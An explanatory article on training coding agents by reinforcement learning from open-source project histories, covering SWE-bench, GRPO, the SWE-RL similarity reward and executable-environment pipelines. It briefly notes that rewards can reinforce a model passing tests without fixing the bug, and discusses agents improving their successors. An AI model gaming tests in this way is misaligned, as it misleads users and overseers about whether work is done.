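# Training coding agents on software-evolution data with reinforcement learning, and how far it lets them improve themselves

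## What the data is, and how reinforcement learning uses it

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository by repeatedly reading files, editing them, running commands and looking at the output until it submits a change. Language models first learn programming by predicting text, much of which is finished source code. Finished code omits the bug report that came first, the version a reviewer sent back, and the reason somebody added a particular test. Open-source projects also keep this history, mostly in public. Since 2025, research groups have used it to train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

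*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) defines software-evolution data as the record of a project's entire history: snapshots of the code, the changes between them, and events such as issues and pull requests. An issue is a written report of a bug or a request for a change. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which other developers review before merging it into the project.

### One bug, from report to merge

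Django, a Python framework for building websites, checks that a new username contains only permitted characters by using a regular expression, a pattern that a piece of text either matches or doesn't. The pattern used to be `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which allows only letters, digits, underscores and four punctuation marks between the start of the name (`^`) and its end (`$`). Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that in Python `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django would accept a username that ended with a line break. Grosse suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead, where `\Z` matches only the true end, called the change trivial, and admitted not knowing how to submit a patch officially.

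The project accepted the report, and a contributor named Ryan Schave took ownership of it. After a patch was submitted, a reviewer objected that its tests did not cover a line break at the *start* of a name. The patch's author found that Django compiles the pattern without Python's multi-line option, so `^` and `\A` behave identically. The author then put `^` back and kept only the `\Z`. The ticket was closed as fixed, and Django's published source code now has `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` in both of its username validators, one for ASCII names and one for Unicode.

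| Step | What stays in the record | In the username bug |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The report and the discussion under it | The faulty pattern, why it fails, a suggested replacement |
| Pull request | The commit it starts from and each commit added to it | New patterns for two validators in one file |
| Review | Comments, and the revisions that answer them | An objection about leading line breaks; `\A` goes back to `^` |
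| Merge | The final patch | `$` becomes `\Z`, twice |
| Test | The test files that the pull request changes | Names ending in a line break, which both validators must reject |

These pieces are stored in separate places. Django keeps its tickets on its own tracker and its code on GitHub, and even GitHub keeps the conversation and the code in separate systems. For each merged pull request, Wei and colleagues had to gather the issues it mentions, the discussion, the review comments, the code before the change and every intermediate commit. The review entries contain information that is missing from any snapshot of the code. Django's source today contains `^` and `\Z`, but only the ticket shows that a developer tried `\A` and that it would have worked just as well.

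### Turning the record into a score

A merged fix usually comes with tests the developers wrote for it, which can also check a model's solution. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that most later work copies, builds its tasks from such fixes. It takes merged pull requests that resolve an issue and also change test files, and splits each one in two. Changes to files with a test-related word in their path become the test patch, and all other changes become the reference patch, which is the developers' own solution. A model attempting the task gets the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but neither patch. It also gets no comments written after the pull request's first commit, since later discussion tends to give the solution away. This precaution makes little difference for the username bug, because Grosse's report already contains a working pattern.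 The task's identifier combines the repository with the pull request number. For example, *XYEval* (2026), a study of how agents respond to bad advice, uses the username bug under the name `django__django-11099`.

Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests twice, once with only the test patch applied and once with the reference patch added. Tests that fail on the first run and pass on the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and they show whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both runs and show whether a fix has broken something else. A later version of the relevant file, Debian's *test_validators.py*, contains both kinds. Each of the two validators has a test that lists names it must reject, including `trailingnewline` followed by a line break. The old pattern accepts that name, so both tests fail on the old code and pass on the new. Another test in the file checks that Django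 rejects a seven-character password when the minimum is eight. This test doesn't involve usernames, so it should pass before and after the fix.

To score a model's patch, the evaluation program restores the repository to the starting commit, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the test command. The patch resolves the issue only if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. A test missing from the output counts as failed, and a patch that will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, scores 0. There is no partial credit, so a patch that corrects the Unicode validator but not the ASCII one also scores 0. The resolve rate is the share of issues that the submitted patches resolve.

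This procedure reduced roughly 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories to 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django. The median reference patch edits one function and changes about 15 lines, but the model has to find those lines in a repository that averages 438,000. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

Two benchmarks derived from this one are the field's standard measures. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the original tasks, checked by hand. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), OpenAI made it with the SWE-bench team because some of the original tasks had vague descriptions, over-specific tests or environments that were hard to set up, though the checking did not remove every defect. SWE-bench Pro is newer, with 731 public tasks, and scores patches in the same way, by running fail-to-pass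 and pass-to-pass tests.

### Agents and pipelines

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) summarizes one agent's session on the username bug. The agent opened the validators file, traced the bug to the trailing line break, and changed the pattern on lines 10 and 20. It then wrote a short script to try the new patterns on a name ending in a line break, saw both reject it, and submitted. Nobody prescribed these steps. The work was a little untidy, since the script didn't show that the old pattern accepted the bad name, and the agent left three new test scripts in the repository. Its patch uses `\A` where Django's developers used `^`, which makes no difference to the behaviour.

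The model only produces text. A program called the scaffold (or harness, in some papers) supplies the prompts, turns the model's text into commands, executes them and returns the output. Scaffold choices that seem minor can change what the model has to work with. The editor in *SWE-agent* (2024), for instance, checks each edit and immediately reports any errors it finds. In one logged case, an edit to another Django file used two functions that the file had not imported. The editor listed both undefined names and showed how the edited file would have looked. An editor without this check would have saved the faulty edit, and the error might have surfaced later or not at all. A resolve rate therefore measures a model together with its scaffold, and rates from different scaffolds aren't directly comparable.

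Other systems don't let the model choose the order of work. A pipeline such as Agentless, which Wei and colleagues simplified for their experiments, first locates the files likely to be at fault, then writes candidate repairs, then generates and runs tests to pick one. If the first stage picks the wrong file, a strict pipeline cannot go back, whereas an agent can notice that its edit changed nothing and look elsewhere. Training is much simpler with a pipeline, though, because each stage is a single question with a single answer.

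Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put the difference formally. In the single-answer case there is one state, the prompt; the model gives one response *a*, receives a reward r(a), and the episode is over. Training maximises the expected value of r(a). An agent instead passes through a series of states, sees only part of each one (it cannot read 438,000 lines at once), and changes the next state by acting. Training then maximises the expected value of a sum over steps:

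```
R(s_0, a_0) + γ·R(s_1, a_1) + γ²·R(s_2, a_2) + ...
```

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action taken, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. When the only reward comes from running the tests at the end, every term but the last is zero. The agent may run fifty commands before it gets a single score, and that score does not show which of them mattered. Zhang and colleagues call this difficulty temporal credit assignment and regard it as largely unsolved for long tasks.

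### Imitation first, then reward

The older way to use the record is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case developers' patches. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token (a word or fragment of a word) of the patch, given the issue, the code and the tokens before it. Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 repositories outside their benchmark, SWE-bench, and trained on the roughly 10,000 that were short enough to use. The larger of their two models, SWE-Llama 13b, resolved 0.70% of SWE-bench when a search program chose which files to show it, and 3.97% when it received exactly the files that the developers had edited. These results come from small models in 2023, so they are weak evidence of what imitation can do today, but the gap between the two scores suggests that much of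 the task was finding the right files.

A more basic limitation of imitation is that it treats one correct solution as the only one. In the case of the username bug, a model fine-tuned on Django's merged patch learns that `^` is right and `\A` is wrong, although the two work equally well. The merged patch also does not record which files the developer opened or what they ruled out. To teach an agent those steps by imitation, somebody must first supply complete working sessions, often from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues add that agents trained to copy recorded tool use tend to reproduce fixed patterns and cope badly with errors that were not in the examples.

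Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the result but no example of the steps. In its simplest form the reward is checkable, meaning a program computes it by a fixed rule. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard version, in which the reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. For code the natural verifier is the test suite, though Wei and colleagues began with a score that is easier to compute, the textual similarity between the model's patch and the reference patch. The model attempts a task several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more probable. Each attempt, from the prompt to the final patch, is called a rollout.

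### Group relative policy optimization

"Better" has to mean better than something. A reward of 1 on a task that the model nearly always solves carries little news, while a 1 on a task that it usually fails is worth learning from. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this by training a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which most of the work on coding agents uses in some form. It samples a group of rollouts on the same task and takes the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of rollout i, the number that determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down, is

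```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the username bug. The first replaces `$` with `\Z` in both validators. The second corrects only the Unicode validator. The third follows the false diagnosis that *XYEval* gives its agents, and strips line breaks in the login form instead of changing the validators. The fourth produces a patch that will not apply. The tests call each validator directly, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

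The mean reward is 0.25, so the successful rollout is 0.75 above the mean and the other three are 0.25 below it. The variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. Dividing each rollout's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the successful rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Advantages calculated this way always sum to zero.

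This calculation follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) in dividing by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which would give +1.5 and −0.5 here. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things the estimate depends on. It changes the size of the values but not their signs.

If all four attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every numerator is 0. If all four succeed, every reward and the mean are 1, so the numerators are again 0. The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then exactly 0, and the model learns nothing from the scores despite the compute used for four full attempts. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that on hard problems, where most rollouts score 0, groups provide little guidance.

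Larger groups help to a degree. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, and its attempts are independent, a group of four contains both a success and a failure in about 19% of cases, and a group of 16 in about 56%. No group is large enough if the model never solves the task. Much of the effort in this field goes into finding or making tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the current model, in large part because GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group.

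Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With eight successes in 16, the division doubles each rollout's distance from the mean. With one success in 16, it multiplies the distance by about four, and the lone success gets an advantage of roughly +3.9. This is useful if the success was a real breakthrough, but training reinforces it just as strongly if it was a fluke or if the model passed the tests without fixing the bug.

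Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Even if the agent that corrected only one validator found the right file and understood the bug, training makes those steps slightly less likely, along with the omission that caused the failure. The difference between good and bad steps emerges only over many groups, because good steps appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones.

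Two further parts of the method keep each update small. For every token GRPO computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the model now in training and its probability under the version that generated the rollout, and then uses the smaller of two quantities:

```
ρ·A    and    clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A
```

The clip function holds ρ within a narrow band around 1, and ε sets the band's width. Once a good token has become sufficiently more likely, or a bad one sufficiently less likely, changing its probability further in that direction does not increase the objective. The objective also includes a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for drifting from a fixed reference model. When a group's scores are all zeros or all ones, only this penalty can change the weights.

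*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A trained reward model scored the answers. Using a test suite instead doesn't change the formula, but each score takes much longer to obtain because somebody has to get an old repository to install and run before any test can pass.

### Four things people call self-improvement

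A model trained with GRPO generates its own training data, in the sense that it produces every rollout. This is one reason people now often speak of coding agents "improving themselves," a phrase that refers to four separate things.

- A model can learn from its own attempts. GRPO is an example, but people still choose the tasks and supply the tests.
- A model can set its own tasks, for instance by planting a bug in a working repository and then practising the repair.
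- An agent can edit its own scaffold: the prompts, the tools, the loop that runs them. The model's weights may stay exactly as they were.
- Agents can do the work that produces the next model, such as writing training code, building test environments or running experiments. What improves here is a successor.

None of these four requires the others. A model can train on old Django bugs without creating its own tasks. An agent might double its resolve rate by rewriting its editing tool while the underlying model stays the same, but the gain would disappear if that model ran in a different scaffold. A company could have agents write most of its training code, then use that code for supervised fine-tuning on human examples. Recursive self-improvement is a stronger claim than any of the four because it requires an AI system to improve its successor's ability to make further improvements. A higher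 resolve rate on Python bug fixes is at best indirect evidence of that.

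## Rewarding resemblance to the developer's own fix

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, judged it too expensive to run the tests for millions of old pull requests. Their method, SWE-RL, published in February 2025, gives a model a bug report and some files, asks for a fix, and scores the fix by how closely its text resembles the patch that the developers merged. This comparison works on any merged pull request, even one from a project that no longer builds. However, a patch can closely resemble the developers' patch and still be wrong.

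### From GitHub's event log to training problems

Wei and colleagues collected every event from January 2015 through August 2024 in GH Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub. They also cloned 4.6 million repositories with their full commit histories. They kept only merged pull requests, and used the last commit that the contributor's branch shared with the main branch as the "before" version of the code, because the main branch often changes while a pull request is open. This gave them 24 million pull requests. They excluded every repository that SWE-bench uses, including Django, so the username bug was not among the training problems.

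Filtering cut the 24 million to about 11 million. The filters dropped pull requests whose title, description or username contained a string such as "[bot]", "dependabot" or "bump", which automated tools leave behind when they raise version numbers. They also dropped empty changes, changes to lock files only, and enormous changes (some developers had uploaded a directory of data files by mistake). Wei and colleagues deliberately kept the filters loose, preferring some noise to the loss of good examples. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 16.4 million raw pull requests, merged and unmerged, for noise. About 38% changed no core source file, 25% looked like the work of bots, and 24.5% had never been merged or approved. Only 18.6% had none of the kinds of noise they checked for. Filters based on names catch only automation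 that is labelled as such, which is a growing weakness now that coding agents open pull requests too.

In an early version of the data, each prompt contained exactly the files that the developers had changed, so the model learned to edit every file it saw. Wei and colleagues therefore asked another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to name files that were relevant to each pull request but unchanged, and added those to the prompts. Zhu and colleagues later addressed the same problem by adding files that a model had wrongly picked when looking for the bug, so that the distractions were realistic.

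The last step selected the problems for reinforcement learning. A pull request qualified if it had at least one linked issue, the issue asked for a bug fix, and the change involved program code. Each of the 1,600 training steps drew 32 problems, so training used at most 51,200 different problems, less than half a percent of the 11 million.

### What the score rewards

The prompt contains the issue and the complete text of each file. The model reasons in writing and then gives its edits in search/replace form: it quotes a passage from the file and supplies the passage that should take its place. A program turns these edits into a patch and computes the reward:

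```
R = −1                                          if the format is wrong
R = similarity(model's patch, reference patch)  otherwise
```

For the similarity, Wei and colleagues used SequenceMatcher, a class in Python's standard library. It finds the longest stretch that two texts have in common, then does the same with whatever remains on either side, and returns

```
ratio = 2M / T
```

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

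Suppose the developers' fix consists of the single line `if x is None:`, which is 13 characters long.

| Model's line | M | T | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if x is None:` | 13 | 26 | 1.00 | Correct |
| `if x is not None:` | 13 | 30 | 0.87 | The opposite of the fix |
| `if x == None:` | 11 | 26 | 0.85 | Usually the same as the fix |

The opposite test scores high because it contains every character of the reference line in the right order, and its four extra characters only increase T. The version with `==` behaves like the reference unless the object in `x` defines equality in an unusual way, but it scores lowest because it has two fewer matching characters.

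The group comparison in GRPO can magnify this small gap. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 1, 0.87 (the inverted test, which reverses the program's logic) and 0.85 (the equivalent fix). Their advantages are about +1.0, +1.0, −0.85 and −1.14, so training discourages the equivalent fix more than the inverted test. If one of the two perfect answers is instead malformed and scores −1, the average falls so far that the other three all receive positive advantages: +0.69 for the exact match, +0.53 for the inverted test and +0.51 for the equivalent fix. While a model still makes many formatting mistakes, the score therefore mostly trains it to format its answers, and distinguishes between fixes only afterwards.

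A small difference lowers the raw score more in a one-line fix than in a longer patch. In a 450-character patch, a stray `not ` lowers the score only from 1 to 0.996, which is arguably worse, because a patch with a fatal error then scores almost the same as a perfect one. The score can also penalize a correct fix. For the username bug, Django merged `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, and the equally good pattern that starts with `\A` scores 0.88 against it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage a model from exploring solutions that work but look different.

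A model can still learn from the score, because it rarely comes close to the developers' text without having found the right place and understood what was wrong. The score also separates near misses from hopeless attempts. Wei and colleagues tested the value of this partial credit by training a second model with an all-or-nothing reward, 1 for a patch identical to the reference and 0 for any other well-formed patch. Both models learned the format about equally well, but the second became worse at repairs, and its average reward was still close to zero when training ended. Developers' patches vary too much for a model to reproduce them exactly, so most groups presumably contained no success to learn from. The experiment shows that partial credit works better than a nearly unreachable target, but it doesn't compare similarity with running the tests, the alternative that mattered later.

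### What 41% meant in February 2025

The model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models. Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of the 32 problems, so the whole run produced about 819,000 attempted fixes without executing any of them.

Testing the trained model, by contrast, took a great deal of execution. For each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, Wei and colleagues sampled 500 patches. Their pipeline, Agentless Mini, ran these against the project's existing tests and kept the patches that broke the fewest. It then ran the remaining patches against 30 tests that the model had written to reproduce the bug. It grouped patches that passed the same set of these tests and scored each group by multiplying its number of patches by the square of the number of tests they passed. It submitted one patch from the highest-scoring group. This resolved 41.0% of the issues, compared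 with 33.6% when sampling 20 patches per issue and 40.0% when sampling 160, so the last 340 patches added one percentage point.

At the time, 41.0% was the best published result among models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and the comparable models had all trained on outputs from GPT-4o or Claude. Seven months later, *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 60.4% for a 72-billion-parameter model in a similar pipeline, with 40 patches and 40 tests per issue. In a comparison of models, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) listed 69.2% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that activates only about 3 billion parameters at a time.

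A smaller experiment gives more durable evidence. Every model got the right files and wrote a single patch, without using tests to choose among several. The experiment compared SWE-RL with a supervised model trained on data from the same pull requests. Pull requests don't contain the developers' reasoning, so Wei and colleagues showed Llama the true patch and had it write explanations, threw out the faulty ones, and mixed the rest with general coding and conversation data.

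| Model | Correctly formatted | Issues repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Original Llama, majority vote of 20 | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the rise from 5.4% in the first row to 34.8% in the last comes from better formatting. The original Llama produced a usable answer for only 12.2% of issues and repaired 5.4%, so about 44% of its usable answers worked, against 36% for SWE-RL. It may have managed the format mainly on easy issues, so the higher rate doesn't make it the better programmer. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is cleaner because both models reliably followed the format. Reinforcement learning was ahead by 5.2 points, or 26 issues out of 500.

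### Did the model learn to reason better in general?

Wei and colleagues, who published the work at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, also reported that the model had improved at five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding, although it had trained only on bug fixes. Their transcripts show it reconsidering its first diagnosis of a bug and trying alternatives. DeepSeek had already reported this behaviour in a model trained on mathematics and competitive programming.

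| Test | Original Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions (library use) | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, inferring a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
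| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 |

The gain in mathematics shrinks most on closer inspection. SWE-RL gained 10.5 points under strict grading, which accepts an answer only in the form that the prompt requests. Wei and colleagues noticed that only their model followed this form consistently, so they regraded the test and also accepted boxed answers, a common convention in mathematics. The gain fell to 2.8 points, so nearly three quarters of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from following the answer format. That is a useful skill, and a penalty of −1 for malformed answers might well teach it.

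Library use did not improve, although the abstract lists it among the gains. The HumanEval+ difference is six of 164 problems, and the MMLU difference is a third of a point. Code reasoning improved clearly, by 11.1 and 13.6 points. But the supervised model predicted outputs almost as well, so the pull-request data may explain more of the gain on that half of the test than reinforcement learning does.

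The claim that supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on average also depends on how MATH is graded. If the five categories count equally, supervised fine-tuning lowers the average from 63.2 to 61.8 under strict grading but raises it from 64.7 to 65.4 under lenient grading. SWE-RL has the highest average under both.

Wei and colleagues say that their model thinks more about each problem, but the table has no run in which the original Llama was prompted to think for equally long. Training on bug fixes may have taught the model new reasoning or taught it to use reasoning it already had. I read the results as good evidence that this training did no harm on other tasks and helped with tracing code, but as weak evidence of a general gain.

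### Pull requests as text to predict

Reinforcement learning used only a small fraction of the pull requests, so Wei and colleagues also tried using the rest for mid-training, in which a model continues to learn by predicting text, as in its original training, but on a large specialised collection. They laid out each pull request as a dialogue and trained the model to predict only what followed the existing code, such as the edits. After this training, which used no reward, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified, ten points below their main SWE-RL model, which is about nine times as large.

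*daVinci-Dev* (2026) applied the idea to agents. A pull request shows which files changed but not how anyone found them, so the paper arranged each one in roughly the order an agent would encounter the material, with the issue first, then the full text of the relevant files, then the edits, commit by commit. Another language model expanded commit messages that were only a word, such as "fix". The resulting dataset had 68.6 billion tokens. The paper then fine-tuned models on recorded agent sessions, with and without first training them on this dataset, and measured their resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent scaffold.

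| Model size and fine-tuning sessions | Without pull requests | With pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, weaker sessions | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, stronger sessions | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| 72 billion parameters, weaker sessions | 38.0% | 46.4% |
| 72 billion parameters, stronger sessions | 56.6% | 58.2% |

The weaker set is a public collection of about 5,000 sessions, recorded mostly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in repositories with artificial bugs. The stronger set has about 18,500 sessions from environments built out of real pull requests, all of which ended with the tests passing. Without any training on pull requests, switching from the weaker set to the stronger one raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 18.6 points. With the stronger set, also training on 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests added 1.6 points, or eight more solved issues. Training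 on only the Python pull requests, 41.9 billion of those tokens, added nothing; the model scored 56.5% with them and 56.6% without.

Pull requests helped much more when no fine-tuning followed. A 72-billion-parameter model mid-trained only on agent sessions, including failed ones, resolved 47.1% of issues, and adding the Python pull requests raised this to 54.8%. Most likely, pull requests teach a model broadly how code changes, and a large enough set of successful sessions teaches much of the same knowledge, or at least the part that SWE-bench measures.

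Zhu and colleagues checked the text itself more carefully. They converted each pull request into search/replace edits, applied these to the old code, and discarded the example unless the result matched the new code exactly. The combination of mid-training on 2 million such examples and then fine-tuning on the separate steps of a pipeline put their 32-billion-parameter model 12.3 points ahead of the standard instruction-following version on SWE-bench Verified.

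Widely used open models have since been trained on pull requests too. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe close to that of Wei and colleagues. The team undoes the patch to recover the old code, adds other files from the repository to put some noise in the prompt, and asks the model for the edit. The model learns by predicting the developers' edit, whereas SWE-RL scores the model's own attempt against that edit. These examples are mixed with trillions of other tokens, so we can't tell from the model's final scores how much they contributed.

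### Scoring the search and leaving the patch alone

The reference patch also records where the developers made their changes, and a program can check a location regardless of how the fix is written. In *CODESCOUT*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained agents only to find the code that needs changing. The agent gets an issue, a copy of the repository and a terminal for searching, and submits lists of files, modules and functions. Nothing in the repository has to run, so the researchers did not install the projects' dependencies or build containers.

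Each list receives an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of submitted items that are right) with recall R (the share of right items that the agent submitted):

```
F1     = 2PR / (P + R)
reward = F1(files) + F1(modules) + F1(functions)
```

For the username bug, an agent that names both the validators file and the login form has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives a file score of 0.67. An agent that names only the login form gets 0. Submitting every file in the project would give perfect recall but almost no precision, so the habit that Wei and colleagues had to train away scores low here.

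Training of the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, collapsed at first. The agent often used all its turns without submitting anything, and its rewards fell towards zero. Sutawika and colleagues added a bonus of 1 for finishing in exactly the last permitted turn, the fourth, and this taught the agent to submit an answer.

After training, the small model scored 68.6 out of 100 for finding files and 40.3 for finding functions on SWE-bench Verified. RepoNavigator, a specialised 32-billion-parameter model, scored 67.8 and 34.1. Comparisons with commercial models depend on the scaffold. With RepoNavigator's tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6 for functions, 3.3 points above the small model. In the plain terminal scaffold it scored 0.4, presumably because it rarely submitted its answer in the required way. After Sutawika and colleagues added a reminder to submit, it scored 61.8, which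 is 21.5 points above the small model with the same basic tools.

This reward avoids the `is not None` problem because it doesn't score the repair itself, so an agent trained on it still needs another way to learn what to write. It also keeps a milder version of the old bias, because some bugs could have been fixed in a different file from the one the developer changed. Sutawika and colleagues drew their tasks from SWE-smith, a collection of artificial bugs, so their model learned to locate those more than bugs that developers had found and fixed.

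### Does practice in a pipeline help a free-running agent?

Wei and colleagues listed the fixed pipeline as a limitation because a model confined to it cannot learn from feedback as an agent can. Evidence also suggests that what a model learns in one setting transfers poorly to others. The Qwen Team found limited transfer even between agent scaffolds. Training on sessions from OpenHands, a popular open-source scaffold, helped little in SWE-agent, though training on SWE-agent sessions transferred moderately well to OpenHands.

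*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a report on an NVIDIA model, contains a direct test. Most of its repair problems had no working environment, so Yang, Liu and colleagues replaced text similarity with a judge, a second language model that rated each patch. A judge can accept a correct fix that is worded differently, but it can also accept a wrong one. Over 40 to 50 steps of this training, the resolve rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in Agentless Mini and from 49.8% to 50.8% in OpenHands, where the model worked as an agent. They take this as a sign that better repair skills carry over between scaffolds. But the OpenHands gain could easily be noise, since it amounts to five issues, and the finished model, after further training with real test results, scores 50.2% with OpenHands in the same report.

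*Kimi-Dev*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes a stronger case for transfer, partly because its pipeline training was much more extensive. That training began with mid-training on about 150 billion tokens, many from pull requests, and continued with worked examples of reasoning. It ended with reinforcement learning, which based the reward on test results instead of the similarity SWE-RL had used. Yang, Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the same public set of about 5,000 agent sessions that *daVinci-Dev* later used as its weaker set. As an agent, the model resolved 48.6% of issues with one attempt each.

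They repeated this fine-tuning from four starting points: the original Qwen model and the model after each of the three stages. The fully trained version needed about 8 million tokens of agent sessions to match the best result that the original model reached with about 400 million. It also continued to solve new issues after 70 turns, while the original levelled off at around 50. To separate the agents' first fixes from their later corrections, they looked at each session after the agent had finished its first fix but before it had tested it. Over three runs of 500 issues, agents built on the original model had a correct fix at that point in 484 cases, and those built on the fully trained model in 605.

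Reinforcement learning accounts for only a small part of this gain. *daVinci-Dev* estimates from a chart that the model scored about 46% as an agent after mid-training alone, compared with 38.0% for the original Qwen model. The later stages, including reinforcement learning, added perhaps two or three points. Without any agent sessions, the fully trained model did worse than the version before reinforcement learning, and Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the pipeline's formats.

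The advantage also disappeared when the agent sessions improved. *daVinci-Dev* fine-tuned the released Kimi-Dev model on the stronger set of sessions and got 56.2%. The original Qwen model, trained on the same sessions without the pipeline training, got 56.6%. This comparison comes from a competing project, and a model that has already been through reinforcement learning may be harder to retrain, but the result matches the pattern for pull requests. Pipeline training helps an agent substantially when good sessions are scarce, but little or not at all when they are plentiful. Producing many good sessions requires repositories whose code can be run.

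## Turning past commits into tasks that can be run and checked

Running a project's tests at an old commit requires recreating the conditions under which they once worked. Researchers do this with an executable environment, which is a container (an isolated file system with its own installed software) that holds the repository at that commit, the libraries it depends on and a working test command. People prepared the environments for early training sets by hand, covering about a dozen Python projects. By 2026, language models were building hundreds of thousands of them. Most commits still never become usable tasks, and a fair number of those that do are flawed.

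### One task, step by step

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) prints the task that its program made from "The new syntax doesn't work", a December 2019 issue in the Python project typedflow.

The program starts with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues in Python repositories whose licences allow reuse. It keeps a pull request if the developers merged it, it resolves exactly one issue, and the issue's description is longer than 10 characters. The change must also touch 1 to 15 files and include both tests and other code.

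The next step is to restore the code to the point where the contributor's branch began and identify what the contributor changed. The original SWE-bench compared this starting point with the merged result, which can include unrelated work that reached the main branch in the meantime. Badertdinov and colleagues compare it with the last commit on the contributor's own branch, if that commit still exists. They then separate the fix from its tests by file. In typedflow, the fix changes one file, where the code now passes each of a node's inputs to the method `set_upstream_node` instead of storing them directly in a dictionary. The test patch adds one line, `assert node_task.cache_table.life == 1`, to an existing test.

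Next, a language model picks out files that probably contain installation instructions, such as the README, and uses them to write a recipe for the container. For typedflow, the recipe specifies Python 3.8, the packages in `requirements.txt`, a C compiler and a command for the test runner pytest. If the installation fails, the model uses the error log to revise the recipe. Tasks from the same minor version of a project share an environment (versions 1.2.3 and 1.2.7 both count as 1.2), because developers usually keep dependencies compatible within a minor version.

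Finally, the program runs the pull request's tests without and with the fix, as in SWE-bench. It requires at least one fail-to-pass test and rejects the task if any of these tests fails with the fix applied. The typedflow test with the new line goes from failing to passing, so the program keeps the task. The program also records the exact version of every installed package, since a later library release could otherwise break the container when someone rebuilds it.

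### Where the candidates are lost

The same group, at the cloud company Nebius, later extended the method to 20 programming languages. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) reports how many pull requests remained after each stage.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of previous stage | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | – | 145,306 |
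| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
| Repository is active enough | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
| Environment works and a test changes from fail to pass | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. The largest early losses occurred because most pull requests change no tests, and most of those that do have no linked issue. These losses reflect developers' habits, not whether the code would run. The researchers also chose to drop projects in popular languages with fewer than 25 stars or 15 closed issues, because each repository requires a setup attempt and about a fifth of the repositories held about four fifths of the tasks.

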